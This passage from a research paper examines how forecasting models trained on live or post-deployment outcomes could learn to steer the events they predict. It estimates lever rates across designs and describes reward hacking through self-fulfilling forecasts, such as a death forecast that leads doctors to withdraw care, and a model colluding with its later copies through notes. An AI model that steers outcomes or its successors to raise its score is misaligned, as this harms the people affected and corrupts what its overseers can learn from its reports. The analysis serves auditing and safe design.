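These results show that training on resolved questions can teach a model habits fitted to the details of the scoring rule. They don't show that the model compares possible reports by their expected score, because ordinary reinforcement of whatever scored well would produce the same habits. Neither result involves influence over the predicted event.

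Working out its own influence takes a model extra effort that never helps on resolved questions, so there is some reason to expect that training won't build this ability. That gives some support to the case for matching beliefs, but less if a capable model already has the ability and only needs to apply it. Treutlein and Hudson concede that a learned model "may be optimizing a different objective when generalizing to new predictions". They also do not regard fixed points as harmless. A model might still influence the world to reach one, and where several exist, which one it reaches may depend on accidents of training.

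Ordinary forecasting tests can't settle the dispute, because they score forecasts against outcomes that are already fixed, and the three policies produce the same forecasts in that case. A useful experiment would train a model only on resolved questions, then give it new questions with a known and strong influence function. It would tell the model in some cases that people will see the forecast and in others that nobody will.

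Those who expect steering would need to show that the published forecasts move from 0.6 towards 1 while the withheld ones don't. They should also test the same base model without the forecasting training, since the result might otherwise have nothing to do with that training. They would also need to rule out overconfidence. Ye and colleagues found that a common variant of GRPO, which divides each reward by the spread within its group, made forecasts too extreme even though every training question had already resolved. One check is to reverse the influence, as in Chan's election model, where a confident forecast makes the race closer. A steering model should then move its forecasts towards 0.5, while an overconfident one would still make extreme forecasts.

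Those who expect honest forecasts would need more evidence than a failure to find steering. A model may report 0.6 because it has learned to report what it believes, or because it cannot work out that reporting 1 would score better. They should first ask the model which report would get the best expected score, and count the result only if it answers correctly. They would then have to repeat the test on more capable models and after longer training. If the model has only weak influence on the outcome, the test provides little evidence either way, because the best-scoring report is too close to the honest one for most experiments to tell them apart.

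## Training on live questions

When a model forecasts an event that has not happened yet, it could have a lever on the outcome, because someone could read the forecast and act on it before the event resolves. The lever rate depends on who receives the model's output in that time, and on what they can and will do about it.

### A day in FutureWorld

Han and colleagues' live system, FutureWorld, collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into yes-or-no questions. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to release, or impossible to check against public evidence. The system then picks 500 for the day.

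The agent starts work at 20:00 and has to search the web at least once before it answers. The system saves each of the day's 2,000 rollouts with its queries, search results and final probability, and fills in the rewards at 20:30 the next evening.

Han and colleagues trained three small, openly available models in this way for eight days. Each model made 16,000 forecasts on 4,000 questions. If the share of questions discarded because they had no outcome stayed at its five-day average of 35.65%, about 2,570 questions and 10,300 forecasts per model were used in training updates. OpenForecaster, which learned from resolved questions, made about two hundred times as many forecasts. Even at a fairly high rate of λ = 0.1%, a live run of this size would contain, on average, only between two and three questions with a lever.

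The discard rule also keeps training from rewarding one kind of steering. If an agent got an event postponed, the question would drop out of training and the agent would receive no reward.

### Who receives the output

In the published design, nobody sees a forecast until the outcome is due. Only the search queries leave the system. They could in principle affect the answer to a question about search traffic, such as which name will top tomorrow's list of searches, but a handful of queries would hardly change the ranking. The event lever rate is therefore close to zero, even though all 500 events are still open.

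Keeping forecasts private gives weaker protection than training on resolved questions, because the protection ends if the forecasts are published. If the developer added a public dashboard, some episodes could give the AI a lever on the outcome, even though the questions, scoring rule and training code had not changed. How many would do so depends on whether people change events because of published odds, and on whether an AI's forecast changes what people believe or do.

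### People who changed an event or its record

The Coinbase earnings call is the clearest case of someone changing the event itself. Brian Armstrong said he read out the five words "to make sure we get those in before the end of the call" (Tangermann, Futurism). He was completing a list, which suggests that the odds on each word did not matter.

The traders who manipulated the Bitcoin price did it for money. Dai and colleagues identify 821 accounts as likely manipulators, out of roughly 243,000 that traded Polymarket's five-minute contract. Those accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. Their decisions depended on how close the contest was, but they could see that directly from the Bitcoin price and would have learned little from an AI's forecast.

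Other people have tried to change the record used to settle a bet. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle Airport also jumped by 4°C on April 6, nine days before the better-known spike. Bets on those two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual amount. Polymarket then switched to a sensor at another Paris airport. The same article mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Changing the story would be a grade lever, as would heating the sensor.

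An older case is closer to what a forecaster that steers outcomes would do. During Berlin's 1999 state election, a newspaper printed a political betting market's prices every day. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* quotes an email in which the local headquarters of the Free Democrats, a small party, asked members to buy the party's contracts because many citizens took the prices for opinion polls. The party wanted a higher published forecast to win more votes.

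Votes are hard to shift this way, though. Free Systems describes a Massachusetts legislative race that ended in a tie and had to be rerun. Researchers told a random group of voters that a single vote had decided the earlier result, and turnout barely changed. In Swiss referendums, heavily publicised close polls seem to raise turnout by a few percentage points. A published forecast could change an election's result by affecting turnout only if the race was already extremely close.

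Everyone in these cases acted for profit, for a party's interest or as a joke, and none of them was responding to an AI's forecast. The cases show that recipients can change events and records within hours, but they are much weaker evidence that a different forecast would have led to a different action.

### Whether AI forecasts move people or prices

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such an effect on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast world events. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the crowd's forecast just before the launch with its first after February 1, 2023, to see whether the crowd had moved towards the probabilities that language models give for the same questions.

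The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But both the crowd and the models were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro controlled for that, the remaining effect was 0.023, so the crowd rose by about half a point when the models were 20 points above it. The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.073, or about one and a half points for the same gap.

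This null result is weak evidence about the present. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covers the first months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on language models, and its comparison forecasts come from later models that Metaculus users could not have consulted at the time. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to a model, because their crowd forecast was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.084 on the study's full set of questions, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models.

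*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time, so that agents forecast events as if they were still open but could not affect them. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 sometimes moved ahead of Polymarket's prices, including on the Super Bowl. It did clearly worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British constituency election.

Some products already invite people to trade on such forecasts. FutureSearch compares the median of several AI forecasts with the price on Kalshi and lists the largest disagreements first. A change in the forecast directly changes the trades of a user who follows that list.

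A trade moves the price further in some markets than in others. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment on 817 markets at Manifold, a site where most users bet for points and prestige. In each market, they randomly chose whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. Other traders undid part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move.

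Large real-money markets are expensive to move. In December 2025, according to Free Systems, a trader would have needed a little over $30,000 to raise the price of JD Vance winning the next presidential election from 30 to 33 cents on Kalshi, and other traders would probably have quickly pushed it back down. The market for Ohio's 2028 Senate race had so few orders that a much smaller sum would have moved its price further.

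In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, and later on Polymarket. They state that the models' trades are too small to influence prices materially. Each model could put at most 15% of its account, or about $1,500, into any one market. That limit supports their claim for a market like the Vance one, but less so for thin markets, because the models may all buy the same side and together put in about $9,000. Spiro found that the errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77.

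Moving a market price usually doesn't affect the event, but the reward may depend on the price. Zhang and colleagues rank the models by account value, which values each open position at the price a buyer is currently offering. They use this measure only for evaluation, but if a developer trained on it, a purchase that drew in other buyers would raise the reward before the event resolved, regardless of the outcome.

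### Estimates for five designs

None of this evidence measures λ directly, so any estimate has to rest on explicit assumptions. Suppose a developer keeps FutureWorld's daily cycle and changes only what happens to the output. The minimum effect is again five percentage points, and the designs are:

- Private: forecasts stay in storage, as in FutureWorld.
- Published: forecasts appear at once on a site with a few thousand readers.
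- Traded on: a fund uses the forecasts to trade in prediction markets and in the underlying assets.
- Sent to clients: organisations receive forecasts on questions that bear on their own decisions.
- Write tools: forecasts stay private, but the agent can post messages and send email while it works.

The table gives a mix of questions and, for each design, the share of each type that contains an event lever. All of these percentages are assumptions based on judgement.

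| Type of question | Share of run | Private | Published | Traded on | Sent to clients | Write tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and other natural events | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prices and economic statistics | 30% | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Decisions by governments and firms | 25% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| Words or acts of one person | 5% | 0 | 2% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
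| Lever rate λ | 100% | about 0 | 0.16% | 0.58% | 0.75% | 0.90% |
| Expected levers in 2,570 questions | | about 0 | 4 | 15 | 19 | 23 |

The zeros for weather would hold even for an audience as large as the Weather Channel app's. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that the app will show Kalshi's probabilities. The zeros for sport are rounded.

Any of the other entries could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the differences between the last three columns are too small to mean much. The gap between those columns and the private design is more reliable, because it depends on whether anyone can see the output.

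If forecasts are published, an auditor should look at the questions about what one person will say or do. These are 5% of the questions in the table but account for nearly two-thirds of the lever rate. Without them, λ would fall from 0.16% to about 0.06%. Removing them would help much less if the forecasts went to clients, because most of the levers in that case concern the clients' own decisions.

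The mix of questions matters as much as the audience. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* puts sport at roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. If a developer drew questions in that proportion and kept the relative shares of the other types, the rate for traded forecasts would fall from 0.58% to 0.08%. FutureWorld balances subjects and removes some similar questions, which improves the training data but also raises the share of small, unusual questions, where levers are most likely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends training on far more questions, taken from public statistics and news articles as well as betting markets, and lists self-fulfilling predictions among the problems to solve.

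Even when a question has a lever, all four rollouts may not be able to steer the outcome. If the fund trades on one forecast and ignores the other three, the 15 questions offer 15 chances to steer instead of 60, although all four rollouts share the outcome. If it trades on the average of the four, each rollout has a quarter of the influence, and many levers would fall below the five-point minimum.

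### Short horizons and thin markets

A short horizon lowers λ because recipients need time to react. Suppose that clients take ten days on average to change a decision, and that the delay follows an exponential distribution. About 10% of them would react within a day, and practically all of them within 90 days. Replacing quarterly questions with next-day questions would therefore remove about nine-tenths of these levers.

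But events that resolve overnight tend to be small, such as the reading at one sensor, the words in one earnings call or the closing price of one asset. A single person or a modest sum of money can change them. Thin trading makes prices easier to move. Dai and colleagues found that 56% of the Bitcoin windows with the largest late pushes fell overnight, when a given sum moves the price furthest, compared with 40% of normal windows. If moving to next-day questions also made easily changed events ten times as common, that would cancel the gain from the shorter horizon.

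A short horizon can even strengthen the lever for recipients who are fast enough. Polymarket also ran a fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract that settled by the same rule as the five-minute one. In the last ten seconds before closing, net order flow on Binance rose by about 50% for the five-minute contract but only about 7% for the fifteen-minute one, and the price did not bounce back after the fifteen-minute contract closed. Over fifteen minutes, ordinary trading usually moves the price too far from its starting point for a late push to decide the result.

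The Manifold experiment suggests the same for a model rewarded on market prices, because a push to the price the evening before has had little time to fade. Auditors should therefore compare a question's horizon with how long recipients need to act and how long others would need to undo the effect. A lever is most likely when the deadline falls between the two.

### When the event is the model's own next forecast

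Next-day questions can't teach a model much about events that are months away, and waiting months for each reward is slow. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes scoring each forecast against the model's next one. To forecast a November election, the developer asks the model in August what it will forecast in September. In September the developer asks what it will forecast in October, and uses the answer to score the August forecast. The October forecast is about the election itself, so the developer scores it against the result in November.

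Arun argues that honest forecasting is the best strategy throughout. If the August model can predict an error in the September forecast, the September model has an incentive to avoid it, so the best prediction of a later forecast is an unbiased estimate of the final result. The scheme resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method in which a model adjusts each estimate towards its own next estimate. Arun mainly wants to get a model to use forecasting skill it already has. The post is a proposal and reports no experiment.

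The August and September forecasts are each scored against the number that the model itself will produce a month later, and the score feeds into training. The recipient is the later copy of the model, which fully controls that number. There is a lever if the later copy sees the earlier forecast and gives it any weight, and none if the developer keeps the two apart. If the earlier forecast stays in the prompt or in a memory file and the later copy relies on it, every forecast except the last has a lever, so λ would be two-thirds in this chain. With a forecast every day for 90 days, λ would be 89 in 90, far above any figure in the table.

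Removing the old forecast from the prompt may not be enough. Han and colleagues let their agents read prediction markets while searching, as most similar systems do. If the developer of a recursive forecaster published or traded on the August forecast, the market prices that the September copy reads could reflect it. Notes can also carry influence from earlier forecasts. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that returns to the same open question several times, compares its earlier attempts and writes guidance for the next one. The guidance may not contain predicted answers, but it can include advice on when to stay cautious, which also affects the next forecast. Milkyway changes only these notes, not the model's weights, so the influence does not enter a training update.

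With this kind of lever, training rewards persuasive explanations more than distorted forecasts. Suppose the September forecast is 0.5 and the news in the following weeks justifies 0.6. If the October copy ignores the earlier forecast and reports 0.6, September's squared error against it is 0.01. If September's explanation pulls the October forecast 60% of the way back towards 0.5, to 0.54, the error falls to 0.0016. The September copy therefore gains from any argument that makes its successor update less, such as a warning that late polls are unreliable.

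With a true chance of 0.6, this raises the October copy's expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.2436, so training on its own score should teach it to disregard the notes. Arun expects this correction because training penalises a biased forecast at each step. The correction fails if the developer rewards the model for its combined score across the whole chain of forecasts. The combined loss of the two forecasts is 0.25 when the October copy reports honestly and 0.2452 when it lets the notes influence its forecast, so the model scores better by updating too slowly. A developer can avoid this by scoring each forecast only on its own target and hiding earlier forecasts from later copies.

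Arun raises the possibility that a model will collude with its later copies, but doubts that it could influence the world much by answering one question repeatedly. That may be right about the election. But the model doesn't have to influence the world to affect the intermediate scores, because they depend only on what the later copy writes.

The October forecast has the same levers as any other live forecast. Arun notes that voters might react to it if it were public, and that the problem may become much harder if the model also acts in the world between forecasts. Such an agent could spend months trying to influence the election before its last forecast, and could leave traces for its later copies to find.

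## Retraining on outcomes gathered after deployment

Hospitals, schools and lenders buy forecasts so that they can treat some people differently. An auditor of a public forecast has to look for the occasional reader who might act on it, but these recipients are expected to act. The developer then records the outcomes for the patients, pupils or borrowers and trains the next model on them. As a result, this third regime gives the model a lever more often than the other two do, although several of the measured effects are small.

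### How the training data come to depend on the model

The 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* gives this loop its standard mathematical form. The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that the developer would observe with that model in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. Here it varies, and the sensitivity, ε, limits how much:

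distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′.

The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For a yes-or-no event, it is the difference between the two probabilities. In the crowdfunding example, raising the forecast by ten points raises the chance of success by five points, so ε is 0.5.

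D(θ) covers the model's inputs as well as the outcomes. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a system that produces hourly risk scores partly from how often nurses assess a patient. If a high score leads nurses to assess the patient more often, it could raise the next score.

In repeated retraining, the developer fits a new model to the data that the last one produced, deploys it, and repeats the process. If the first crowdfunding model forecasts 0.3, 45% of campaigns succeed, so the next model forecasts 0.45, and 52.5% succeed. The next two forecasts are 0.525 and 0.5625, and each round halves the remaining distance to the fixed point at 0.6.

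*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining settles at a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of the loss. For a single forecast under the Brier score, both equal 2, so retraining settles whenever ε is below 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in this example. The theorem gives no guarantee for language models, because its proof needs a loss that curves upwards everywhere, and a large neural network's loss does not.

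Thresholds can break the condition even in simple models, because a tiny change in the forecast can cause a large change in what people do. Suppose a doctor steps in whenever a patient's forecast risk of an emergency admission is 30% or more, and that this cuts the true risk from 40% to 20%. The first model forecasts 40%, so the doctor steps in and 20% of these patients are admitted. The model retrained on those outcomes forecasts 20%, so the doctor doesn't step in and the risk returns to 40%. Further retraining keeps alternating between the two forecasts and never settles on either.

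Scotland's health service faced a version of this problem. Its SPARRA score estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency admission in the next year, and family doctors can look it up. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was built from records of 2013 to 2018, when doctors were already using version 3. If doctors had successfully helped patients with some risk factor, that factor would look harmless in the new training data, and version 4 would score those patients too low. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores, which slightly reduces accuracy. In the example above, the higher score stays at 40%, so the patient keeps getting help.

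*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that a forecaster can be right on average even when outcomes jump at a threshold, provided that it may choose its forecasts partly at random. For these patients, it could forecast just under 30% half the time and just over 30% otherwise. Half of them would then get help, and 30% would be admitted. The forecasts would be right on average but useless for telling which patients will be admitted. The paper also shows that forecasts can pass every such test of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

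### Passive feedback and reinforced steering

In these examples, a model's forecasts change the outcomes, and retraining fits the next model to the changed outcomes. The procedure never favours a forecast for changing an outcome.

Suppose the crowdfunding model forecasts 0.6 and the developer considers 0.8 instead. In the existing records 60% of campaigns succeeded, so the expected loss is 0.28 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.24 for 0.6. The developer therefore rejects 0.8, although publishing it would have cut the loss to 0.22. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction*, separates two effects, learning and steering. Learning means doing well on the current data, where 0.8 is worse by 0.04. Steering is the further change in loss that comes from moving the data, here an improvement of 0.06.

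Retraining on old records therefore creates levers without rewarding their use. The developer scores the new model on the old outcomes and never uses the score of the forecast that changed them, so the run contains no rewarded steering samples, however high its lever rate.

That changes once the developer compares forecasts by their losses after publication. Reinforcement learning does this if the reward for each deployed forecast is its own score. So does a company that runs two versions of a model on different customers and keeps the one that scores better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe algorithms that do this deliberately, by deploying slightly altered models, measuring the loss after each deployment, and adjusting the model in whichever direction lowers the loss.

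Such methods favour predictable outcomes, including terrible ones. Fybish and Susnjak discuss models that forecast whether a patient will die, where a high forecast may lead doctors to withdraw treatment. Suppose a patient has an even chance of survival with full care, but a forecast of a 95% chance of death leads doctors to withdraw it, which raises the chance of death to 95%. With full care, a forecast of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. The 95% forecast has an expected loss of about 0.05 once care is withdrawn. Steering the outcome therefore reduces the loss by about 0.20, five times as much as in the crowdfunding example.

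Checking accuracy after deployment would not expose the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model whose use harms patients can continue to separate high-risk from low-risk patients well, and that a decline in this ability may be a sign of benefit. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a helpful model can look inaccurate. If the model forecasts dangerously low blood pressure and staff give fluids in time, the pressure holds and the forecast appears to have exaggerated the risk.

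### Estimating the lever rate from measured effects

Estimating λ requires both the size of the forecast's effect and the share of people for whom a different forecast would have changed a decision. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* splits the effect of a medical alert into how often it adds a treatment and how often that treatment prevents the event. If the alert adds a treatment half the time and the treatment works half the time, a 20% chance of the event falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or five percentage points, which just meets the minimum effect used so far.

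The estimates below keep that minimum. They give the λ that would result if a developer rewarded each deployed forecast with its own score. Most of the studies measured how forecasts affected people and did not train a model in this way.

#### Hospitals

Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, which rates a patient's risk of sudden decline from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A score of 65 triggered an alert to the nurse and doctor, who were asked to meet and go through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest scores fell just above and just below 65. This method, a regression discontinuity, treats patients close to the threshold as if chance had decided who got the alert.

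The alert reduced the combined rate of emergency team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Gallo and colleagues found no such change at a score of 65 in wards where staff could not see the scores, which makes a coincidence less likely. They found no significant effect on deaths.

Of 9,896 patients, 771 reached the threshold, and another 603 came within seven points of it. λ is about 8% if the estimated effect holds for all the patients who reached the threshold, and about 14% if the model could also have moved the other 603 across it. The lower end of the confidence interval is well under five points, so the true figure could be close to zero.

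Rare events give a much lower rate. In a one-year trial, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of those patients within a day. Of the patients they reassessed or treated, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.07% of the other alerted patients. That difference of about one percentage point is far below the minimum. The comparison is also weak because staff chose whom to reassess. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* raises this objection to a similar study of sepsis alerts, since staff may respond faster when a patient is plainly ill or a shift is well staffed.

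Deaths among high-risk patients are common enough for an alert to matter. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study of the same Epic index in 11 hospitals, covering 23,132 such patients, whose death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The average drop of 4.5 points is just below the minimum, though the drop for some groups of patients may have been above it.

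For simpler hospital scores, the evidence is mixed. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* pools 11 studies and finds 21% lower odds of death, but rates the evidence as low-certainty. One of the studies found no effect.

#### Wisconsin's schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled about 11% of students high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared students on either side of each cut-off. It estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). It estimated that a moderate label instead of a low one raised the rate by 2.2 points, with an interval that also includes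 zero.

At face value, neither effect reaches five points, so λ would be zero. If the true effect of the high-risk label is near the top of its interval and applies to everyone given that label, λ would be about 11%.

There are reasons to expect the lower end. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not tell schools how to act on the scores or keep systematic records of what the schools did. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of another early-warning system in 73 schools. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

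Wisconsin's forecasts were far too pessimistic. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the typical forecast was about 35% for White students and 60% for others. An effect of about five points from the warnings cannot explain errors of 45 and 20 points, so most of the pessimism must have come from the model, though an auditor might take it as evidence that the warnings worked.

#### Search results

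When a platform puts the item it expects a user to choose at the top of the page, the user becomes more likely to choose it. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this with a browser extension that rearranged search results at random for 85 volunteers over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by 27 points.

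They use these results to estimate performative power, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by switching to one of its alternative arrangements. In symbols,

performative power = max over a of the average of |outcome under the current arrangement − outcome under a|.

This measures the average size of the effect, while λ is the share of cases in which the effect exceeds a minimum, but the average sets a lower bound on λ. No search can have an effect above 100 points. If a share λ of searches had the full 100 and the rest had just under five, the average effect would be about 100λ + 5(1 − λ). An average of 27 points therefore requires λ to be at least 22/95, or about 23%. The true share is probably higher, since few searches can have an effect as large as 100 points.

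In every order that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the result in first place received the most clicks. A developer who retrained on those clicks would find that they more or less confirmed whichever ranking had been shown, even if it was not the best one. Google's own order still had an advantage, because its usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first.

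#### Credit, traffic and conversation

The usual credit and traffic examples are illustrations without measurements. In the credit example from *Performative Prediction*, a bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. For a borrower with a 10% chance of default, the higher rate would have to raise that chance to 15% to meet the minimum, so λ is probably low for ordinary loans. It could be higher for people already close to default.

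Traffic forecasts tend to make themselves wrong, because drivers move to roads forecast to be clear. The effect depends on how many drivers use the app. An app used by 1% of drivers could hardly change the traffic on a main road, but one that most drivers follow could change it on any road with a good alternative.

A chatbot that predicts how a user will respond to its own message, such as whether they will approve of it or reply, is at the top of the scale. The message is the main cause of the response, and in almost every conversation the model could have written one that changed the probability of that response by five percentage points. Experiments with simulated users, described later, test what happens when only 2% of them can be exploited.

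| Forecast event | Evidence of influence | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature | None expected | About 0 |
| Cardiac arrest on a ward | 1 point, not randomised | About 0 |
| Graduation in Wisconsin | 4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) | 0 to 11% |
| Default on an ordinary loan | No measurement | Below 5%, by judgement |
| Emergency care at Stanford | 10.4 points (0.8 to 20.1) | 8% to 14%, if the effect is real |
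| Congestion on a road | No measurement | From 0 to most forecasts, by share of drivers |
| Click on the top search result | 19 points for one place, 27 for two | At least 23% |
| Reply to the model's own message | The message causes the reply | Close to 1 |

Except at the two ends, these figures depend heavily on the five-point minimum. With a four-point minimum, the Wisconsin estimate would rise from zero to about 11%.

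### How often the loop closes

How often training gives a model a lever on the outcome it predicts also depends on how many outcomes enter its training data and how soon. Wisconsin trained a new model for each grade every year, using the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. A grade contains about 65,000 students, so one model could train on about 325,000 records. But students who received a forecast in eighth grade did not graduate until four years later. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on the eighth-graders of 2011–12 to 2015–16, and only the last three of those cohorts had received forecasts.

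On that schedule, the 2018–19 model was the first trained on outcomes that the forecasts might have changed. The effects of that model's own forecasts would have entered training five years later, in 2023–24, but the state ended the system in 2023. In more than a decade of use, the system therefore completed only one full cycle in which forecasts could affect outcomes and those outcomes could train a later model.

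Scotland's health service retrained its model even less often. It recalculated everyone's score each month but fitted version 3 only once, in 2012, and kept it unchanged for a decade. Version 4 was then trained in a single batch on 12.8 million records covering 4.8 million people.

FutureWorld, by contrast, updates its model daily but keeps the forecasts private. If a developer kept the daily updates and sold the forecasts to hospitals like Stanford's, the model would have a lever on the outcome of about 200 to 360 of the roughly 2,570 questions scored in an eight-day run. With ordinary questions and published forecasts, it would have a lever on about four. The developer could avoid those levers by updating only on forecasts it withheld, but the hospitals would be paying to see the forecasts.

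Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing a new model after every update with collecting more data between releases. Releasing after every update works well when forecasts have little influence on outcomes, because the data hardly change. When forecasts have a strong influence, the model reaches the stable point faster if it learns from a larger batch of data before each release.

### When a forecast decides whether anyone sees the outcome

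A lender learns whether a borrower defaults only if it makes the loan. Fybish and Susnjak note that later training data may therefore contain only approved applicants. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes are observed.

Selective labels can make a poor forecaster look good. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose forecast risk of default is 10% or more, and the model mistakenly assigns a 20% risk to a group of reliable applicants. The lender rejects them all, so it never collects the outcomes that would show the forecast was wrong. Wisconsin did not have this problem because the state learned whether each student graduated, regardless of how the student was labeled.

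A model's average score can also improve if its forecasts lead the lender to reject the applicants who are hardest to predict. Suppose 900 applicants have a 2% chance of default and 100 have a 9% chance. If the model forecasts these chances correctly, the lender approves everyone and the average expected Brier loss is 0.0258. If the model forecasts 11% for the riskier group, the lender rejects them, and the average loss on the remaining loans is 0.0196. The loss falls by about a quarter, even though the forecasts are less accurate and nobody's chance of default has changed.

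Whether training rewards exaggerated forecasts depends on how the developer handles missing outcomes. If rejected applications are dropped, as unresolved questions are in FutureWorld, the exaggerated forecasts are not scored and so receive no reward. But choosing between whole models by their average loss would still favour the one that exaggerates. The worst choice is to record a missing outcome as a reward of zero. Zero is the highest possible reward under the negative Brier score, so every rejection would count as a perfect forecast.

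Missing outcomes also make λ harder to estimate. Suppose a lender rejects 300 of 1,000 applicants, and 70 of the 700 loans it makes contain a lever. Because only scored episodes count, λ is 10%, but dividing by all 1,000 forecasts would give 7%. Perdomo and colleagues compared graduation rates on either side of a threshold. An auditor can't compare defaults that way at the approval threshold, because rejected applicants have no loans to default on. The comparison is possible at a threshold that changes only the interest rate, because the lender sees repayments on both sides.

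The lender can learn how rejected applicants would repay only by making some loans it would normally refuse. If it approves one in twenty of those applicants at random and counts each result twenty times, it gets an unbiased estimate of how the whole group would have repaid. But with 300 rejections, that is only 15 loans, and a single default would move the estimate by almost seven percentage points.

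## When a policy-gradient learner reinforces steering

The lever rate sets an upper limit on the number of rewarded steering samples. The actual number also depends on how often the model tries to steer and how often those attempts reach someone and work.

### The sample budget

The expected number of successes is a product of four factors:

rewarded steering samples = scored rollouts × λ × s × d

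Here s is the chance that the model tries to steer when a lever is present, and d is the chance that its output is the one people receive and then has its effect.

Suppose a developer ran Han and colleagues' live system for eight days and published one of every four rollouts. The run would have about 10,300 scored rollouts, and λ for published forecasts was roughly 0.16%. If the model attempts to steer in 1% of the rollouts where it could, and half the published attempts work, d is one-eighth and the expected number of rewarded steering samples is 0.02 per run, or about one in every fifty runs. With the same attempt and success rates, a company that scored two million forecasts like those at Stanford Hospital could expect 800, because λ would be 8% and, with one forecast per patient, d would be one-half.

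The least certain factor is s. Ordinary randomness produces some attempts at steering. The rollouts in the ceasefire example were split between 0.1 and 0.3, and a forecast that is twenty points too high by chance moves a crowdfunding campaign as much as one that is too high on purpose. Wording that persuades a particular reader to act is much less likely to appear by chance.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models reinforcement learning with noisy rewards, shows that a behaviour with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, but a text with a probability of one in a billion is so unlikely to appear in a run of two million rollouts that the result is effectively the same.

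The formula uses the starting value of s. If training begins to reinforce steering, s rises, so later parts of the run supply more samples than the formula predicts.

### Which gradients reward influence

A learner can steer successfully many times and learn nothing from it if its updates ignore how its forecast affects the event. Treutlein and Hudson distinguish two ways of calculating the update. One differentiates the score while treating the recorded outcome as a constant. The other, the policy gradient, compares the rewards of different sampled outputs, whatever produced those rewards.

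For the crowdfunding campaign, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the slope of the expected Brier loss has two parts:

slope = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

The first part measures how the loss changes with the report if the outcome stays as it is. The second measures how the loss changes because the report affects the event, with f′(p) = 0.5. A negative slope means a higher report would reduce the loss.

| Report p | Slope with the outcome fixed | Slope from moving the event | Total slope |
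|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
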